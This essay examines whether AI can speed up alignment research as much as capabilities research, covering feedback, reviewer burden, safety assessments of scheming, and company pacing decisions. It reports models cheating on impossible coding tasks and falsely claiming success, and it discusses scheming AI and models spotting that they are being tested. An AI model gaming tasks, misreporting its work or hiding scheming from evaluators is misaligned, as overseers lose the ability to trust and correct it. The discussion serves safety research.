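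Mathematics has a heavy burden of knowledge and an excellent feedback signal, so AI's rapid progress there suggests that feedback matters more to AI than the burden does. One field can't settle the question, however. The progress may also be due to the large amount of effort AI companies have put into mathematics and the large published literature they can train their models on.

### What alignment has instead

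Alignment has no equally reliable checker, so Chen and colleagues combined several substitutes: test questions hidden from the agents, a benchmark whose identity and contents were also hidden, programs that read the agents' code, and multi-turn audits in which another model tried to provoke bad behaviour.

Tests like these only sample a model's behavior, whereas a proof covers every case. If a model behaves well in 300 randomly chosen situations, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in no more than about 1% of such situations. For a model used a million times a day, 1% would still be 10,000 failures a day. We also learn less from the tests about situations unlike those in the sample.

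Higher-ranked methods may not produce safer behaviour. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the ranking for deception, on a scale where lower numbers are safer. A method near the middle scored 5.4 and the top method scored 5.7, a difference within the margin of error, so the agents' progress from the middle of the ranking to the top may not have made the model more honest.

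Mathematicians face a smaller version of this problem. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that experts still have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant to prove. They can do this by reading the statement and its definitions, without going through the proof. But to confirm that a set of benchmarks measures deception, alignment researchers have to consider every kind of question in it and everything it leaves out. For some alignment tasks, nobody has a trustworthy test.

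### Which research might AI speed up first?

Feedback also has a large effect in a forecast that one researcher posted on an online forum. The forecaster asked in which order AI would make ten areas of AI research progress ten times as fast as today. Five were safety areas and five were capabilities areas. The forecaster rated each on seven factors from 1 to 10, with 10 the easiest to automate, and averaged these ratings with those of three AI systems, giving the human ratings more weight. The table shows the average rating for each group:

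| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Little dependence on computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Routine engineering rather than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by a misaligned AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Data to train AI on | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
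| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Better feedback adds about 1.2 points to the lead of capabilities research, while capabilities research's greater need for computing power reduces that lead by about 1.1 points. If safety research had equally good feedback, its average would rise to 6.39, almost level with capabilities research. None of the factors measures the burden of knowledge. The closest is probably the amount of data to train AI on, which has the smallest weight.

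The groups' scores overlap. Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model act as an agent, scores highest, at 7.35, and alignment theory lowest, at 4.04. But improving pretraining methods, at 5.37, scores below interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, and AI control (preventing harm from a model that may be misaligned). The forecaster spent about a week on the exercise and warns that the results are sensitive to the weights.

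The scores also don't measure how well the work divides among many agents or which steps still need people. If people must do 20% of the work in one area at today's speed, that area can go at most five times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. If they must do only 5%, and AI does the rest 50 times as fast, the area goes about 14 times as fast. An area with a lower score could therefore reach a tenfold speed-up first. If Soares is right about long serial chains, extra agents would also help alignment less than its score suggests, though faster agents could still shorten each step.

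An area with a low average score can still contain problems that are easy to automate. Wen and colleagues chose a problem in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI that is smarter than they are. The forecaster gave that area 4.76, the second-lowest score, yet agents did very well on a version of the problem with a clear measure of success. Anthropic cautions that the team picked the problem because it was unusually suitable for automation, and that alignment research often involves "fuzzier" problems than capabilities research does.

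Task length differs little between the two groups in the forecast, although one commenter thought that capabilities tasks take longer. The commenter argued that once models can do most week-long tasks, capabilities researchers may need tests that last for weeks to tell whether a new model is better. Many safety tests use shorter tasks. Chen and colleagues have the opposite worry, that the more serious alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities.

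### What AI companies say about their own research

Statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and researchers at Meta don't show whether AI is speeding up alignment or capabilities research more, because none gives separate figures for the two. In April, Anthropic said that frontier models were contributing to the development of their successors, and that Claude could meaningfully speed up alignment experiments. In September, OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of creating an automated research intern. In October, Li and colleagues at Meta wrote that the best results still come from agents working with people.

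METR's estimate for Anthropic is more precise, but it comes from outside the company and doesn't separate alignment from capabilities research either. It implies that AI alone has made the company's research about 1.8 times as fast, far less than the tenfold speed-up in the forecast.

The amount of work that agents do can also be a poor guide to progress. The nine agents in the April experiment did a total of 800 hours of research in five days, but Wen and colleagues found no clear benefit when they tried one of the resulting methods on a commercial model. Companies could learn more by timing similar alignment and capabilities projects with and without agents, and checking how many of the results still hold on their next model.

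## What the burden means for plans to automate alignment research

Some safety researchers want AI to do far more than run experiments that have a ready-made score. Carlsmith hopes people can build an AI that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), following the alignment researcher Jan Leike. It would help people align a more capable successor, which would then help align the next system, and people would hand over more of the work at each step.

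People could keep a role for a long time. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" to mean the point when humans no longer do anything that matters for the quality or safety of the research. Before then, the AI could work without waiting for approval while people read the results and stepped in if they saw a problem.

### Why not leave alignment to people?

Carlsmith used to judge how hard alignment was by asking whether people could align a superintelligence, an AI far smarter than any human, without AI help, but he now thinks this was the wrong question. Anyone who could do that could also build an alignment MVP, an AI that matches the best human researchers, because a weaker system should be no harder to align. But people might manage to align an MVP and still need its help to align anything smarter.

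Carlsmith also worries about speed, since human researchers are slow and scarce. Suppose that at today's pace capabilities researchers are ten years from superintelligence and alignment researchers also have ten years of work left. If AI makes capabilities research five times as fast, superintelligence arrives in two years, and alignment researchers working without AI will have done two years of their work. If AI also makes alignment research three times as fast, they will have done six. Automating alignment research is therefore not enough by itself if AI speeds up capabilities research more, and Carlsmith still wants developers to hold back capabilities even if his plan works.

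### Few examples and few teachers

Because alignment research is young, human newcomers have less to read, but an AI researcher is harder to train. Developers improve a model at a task by showing it examples of good work or by having experts rate its attempts, and Carlsmith points out that alignment is short of both. As a shortcut, he considers training an AI to imitate a top researcher until people trust it to act as that researcher would, even where they can't check the answer. This would take a large amount of the researcher's work, and the researcher's papers may not show the thinking behind them. Kidd's mentors would also be hard to imitate, because they know much that they have not written down.

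Writing that knowledge down would help both human newcomers and AI systems. But the people who could do it also have to mentor newcomers, judge research produced by AI systems and do their own research. Suppose the field has 50 such experts, and each spends four hours a week rating AI-produced research. If a careful rating takes two hours, they produce about 5,000 ratings a year, using about 10,000 hours they could have spent on other work.

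That might be enough for some purposes. When Chen and colleagues had an agent train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the agent used only about 2,400 examples, 100 to 1,000 times fewer than developers of some open models have used for alignment training. However, those examples taught the model to avoid ten known kinds of bad behaviour, and teaching research judgement may take many more. Carlsmith has no special remedy for the shortage of data and thinks it could be a more fundamental barrier than a lack of money or staff.

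### From producing research to judging it

Even if an AI researcher is well trained, people must still decide which of its results to believe. The agents in the August experiment made 1,601 attempts, and one person spending an hour on each would need 40 working weeks to check them all. Chen and colleagues made checking easier by having a model reject any method whose code did not match the agent's short paper about it. People could then follow a method without rerunning it, though they had to trust the model's comparison.

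Reviewers could specialise, as researchers do in Jones's model, but somebody would still have to combine their verdicts. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute think this is one of the steps where automation could go badly wrong. Their May 2026 paper considers an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next AI is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). People would use the assessment to decide whether to deploy that AI, which would then help assess its own successor.

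They assume that the AI researchers are not sabotaging the work, but argue that the assessment could still be convincing and wrong. This is because it depends on hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what a test shows. If a model answers honestly in a thousand test conversations, that is some evidence about how it would behave with control of a company's computers, but nobody has a formula for how strong that evidence is.

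Another difficulty is combining results that might all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose an assessor thinks there is an even chance that a new AI is scheming and has ten tests. An AI that isn't scheming passes each test 90% of the time, and one that is scheming passes 30% of the time. If the tests are independent and the AI passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000. But if all ten tests rest on one theory of how AI models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and a scheming AI would also pass each test 90% of the time, the chance that it is scheming is still about 9%. It would stay at about 9% even if the AI passed a hundred more tests based on the same theory.

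Specialised reviewers could easily miss an assumption like this. If ten reviewers split 100 papers evenly, nobody reads both papers in 91% of the possible pairs. One commenter on the institute's work compared the problem to finance before 2008, when analysts' models of mortgage risk looked sound individually but all relied on data from years in which house prices had only risen.

So automation could reduce the burden of knowledge on the people who produce research but increase it on those who evaluate it. There may be few evaluators, but they would decide whether an AI is safe to use.

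### Why AI's mistakes may be harder to catch

Human research contains errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors in AI research to be harder to find. Some would give reviewers more to learn, much as a growing field does for newcomers:

| Reason | How errors escape | Does it give reviewers more to learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of research | People cannot read everything carefully or trace how the results depend on one another | Yes |
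| Unfamiliar mistakes | Agents go wrong in ways that human researchers do not | Yes, until reviewers know the patterns |
| Arguments people cannot follow | A solution may use concepts unlike any that humans have | Yes at first, but eventually no amount of study may be enough |
| Correlated research | Agents with the same training tend to be wrong together | Partly, since shared weaknesses are harder to trace in a larger body of work |
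| Training for human approval | The errors that remain are the ones people overlook | No |

An agent might make an unfamiliar mistake, such as putting a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested. A reviewer who had seen this once would know to check file names. But models can also recognise who wrote a text from clues too subtle for most people to notice, and experience helps a reviewer less in spotting those.

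Training for approval is closer to the problem of weak feedback. Suppose an agent's papers contain 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they find 74 and miss 26. After developers train the agent on the reviewers' verdicts, it makes only eight obvious errors but still makes all 20 subtle ones. Reviewers now find about nine errors and miss about 19. They find 88% fewer errors than before but miss only 28% fewer, so the agent seems to have improved far more than it has. If the reviewers learn to spot some of the subtle errors, further training will remove those and leave the ones they still can't see.

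Most of this is argument rather than measurement. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which models faced impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These results are good evidence that models produce misleading work when a task is too hard for them, but they don't show that reviewers will miss such work, because anyone who knows a task is impossible can easily recognise a false claim to have completed it.

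### Can people check what they could not have produced?

Checking research often takes less time than producing it. If checking takes a tenth as long, the roughly 600 people McAleese counted in technical safety could check ten times as much work as they could produce, provided they did nothing else. They could check only twice as much if checking takes half as long, and adding more AI agents would not raise either limit.

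The advantage is also smaller for good research than for bad. A reviewer can reject a paper after finding one serious mistake, but to accept it they need to be fairly sure there isn't one. Carlsmith adds that people usually have some evidence about how a human colleague works, including whether the colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer. With an AI, they may have less of this evidence and need to check the work itself more thoroughly.

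One commenter on the institute's argument expected reviewers to discount all research done by AI, because they would know that some of it was poor but not which parts. If so, millions of AI-written papers might change people's minds only as much as thousands of human ones, and the main harm would be wasted research rather than false confidence. But companies that want to release a model have a reason to trust favourable results too much.

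AI could also reduce how much reviewers have to learn. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to capture its findings. To score the result, a second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the originals. Reviewers would have less to read and fewer dependencies to trace. But a high score would not prove the conclusions right, because the new studies could accurately reproduce a mistake that ran through the old ones.

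Another way to help reviewers is to break a hard judgement into easier ones, or to have two AIs debate it. Carlsmith suspects that this has limits when the judges know too little. He doubts that a huge team of online gig workers could assess a new string theory paper, even if the job were divided into small tasks and they could hear AIs debate it. He is more hopeful about checking an alignment MVP, because its work would only need to match that of the top human experts, and some of those experts would be doing the checking. Bowkis and colleagues are less confident, because some of the smaller questions, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, would still be matters of judgement on which experts disagree.

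People may not need to follow all the reasoning behind a result if they can test it. Carlsmith thinks building an alignment MVP may mostly take the kind of experimental work researchers already do. Once AI can do that work well, it could run many experiments on ways of judging the conceptual research that nobody can test directly. For instance, it could compare forms of debate to see which help people reach the right answer. But he accepts that the final case for trusting such an AI is partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

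Some tests are also too dangerous to run. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) compares this to testing medicines. Giving a drug to a patient is the most direct test of whether it works, but the patient may die. Experiments in a dish are safe but may not show what would happen in a person. Capabilities researchers can usually find a test that is both fairly safe and fairly direct, because a good idea eventually improves a model's scores or a company's profits. In alignment, the most direct test would be to release the system. Griffin thinks automated alignment research can keep up with capabilities only if people find tests that are direct enough to be useful and safe enough to repeat.

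Researchers could measure the burden on reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing how much AI assistance helps non-experts with tasks that only experts can otherwise judge. Suppose experts find 70% of the flaws in a set of papers, non-experts find 20% alone, and non-experts with AI assistance find 60%. The assistance has then closed 80% of the gap, and reviewers may need much less training than the amount of research suggests. If non-experts find only 25% with assistance, reviewers still need to know the field. Even a good result would not show whether AI could similarly help experts review work that nobody fully understands.

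### Who should learn what

People who think alignment has the heavier burden of knowledge have the strongest reason to train more researchers now, because newcomers will take a long time to become useful. But automation should change what newcomers study. Agents can already do much of the work of the contributors and engineers whom Kidd found relatively easy to train. Agents may take longer to replace research leads, and good reviewers need much the same knowledge as leads. People training to be reviewers can spend less time learning to write code and more learning how experiments can mislead.

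Beginners often learn that kind of judgement by running experiments for more experienced researchers. If companies give those experiments to agents, they may save money now but have fewer competent reviewers later. Trainees could instead practise on AI-written research with known faults. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team, with help from other agents, tries to find them. They propose it as a way to learn which errors escape detection, but it would also give trainees a list of the mistakes they missed, which most real research can't provide.

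If alignment is easy to enter, as the opposing position holds, newcomers have less need for years of preparation. But agents may soon do the tasks that newcomers learn quickly, and do them more cheaply. A better use of easy entry might be to recruit reviewers who have learned to weigh evidence in other fields. Engineers who assess complex systems already have methods for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on one another, and forecasters have to combine overlapping judgements. They would need to learn some machine learning, but they would already have part of the training that an overall safety assessment requires.

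If weak feedback is the main problem, adding reviewers would help less, because they might keep disagreeing. The money would then be better spent on measurements. For example, researchers can deliberately train a model to have a hidden goal and check whether a detection method finds it. They can also build simulated workplaces where an AI could misbehave without hurting anyone. A trained reviewer can read only so many papers, while a good test helps every later researcher, human or AI. But a bad test can do damage just as widely, because thousands of agents may optimise for it.

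If the deadline were the end of 2027, experienced researchers would again be the best recruits. Building tests is worthwhile under any of the forecasts, because agents can use a test as soon as it exists and it stays just as useful after its designer leaves.

### Buying time

More time would help under all three positions. Depending on the position, people would use it to finish training, to split up more of the work, or to develop better tests. One way to gain time is to let safety researchers use each new model first. The forecaster who ranked areas of AI research by how easily AI could speed them up suggested a one-month head start, and also proposed that companies commit a fixed share of their computing power to automated safety research.

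In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that he recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait. Safety researchers can benefit from the wait only if they have computing power and staff ready to use it.

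Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 14-day wait, if kept up as AI takes over more of the research, would delay AI that can replace human AI researchers by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, on the generous assumption that the wait applied to every small improvement in a model from January 2027. Both figures are medians with a lot of uncertainty. For someone who starts a year of training now and faces a deadline at the end of 2027, the shorter wait would extend their working time from one month to about six weeks, and the longer one would extend it to three months. Someone who needs two and a half years of training would still finish too late in either case.

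Agents could do much more with 14 days than newcomers could. A team of agents like the one in the August experiment could complete seven 48-hour runs and produce about 1,000 methods. One person reviewing them all in two working weeks would have less than five minutes for each. A head start of this length is therefore most useful for problems that already have good tests.

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, who calls this a substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. The change in staffing may matter more. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least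 six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. A hundred people working for six weeks would add about 11 or 12 person-years. Those who need three months to learn the safety material would still be learning when the six weeks end, so the move will help sooner in jobs close to what people already do.

The time needed depends on how much progress alignment still has to make. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary and would probably require an agreement with China, since the American lead is much shorter than the slowdown he thinks is needed. With that much time, it would again make sense to train newcomers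 from the beginning, and reviewers could study AI-made research for years before anyone had to rely on it.
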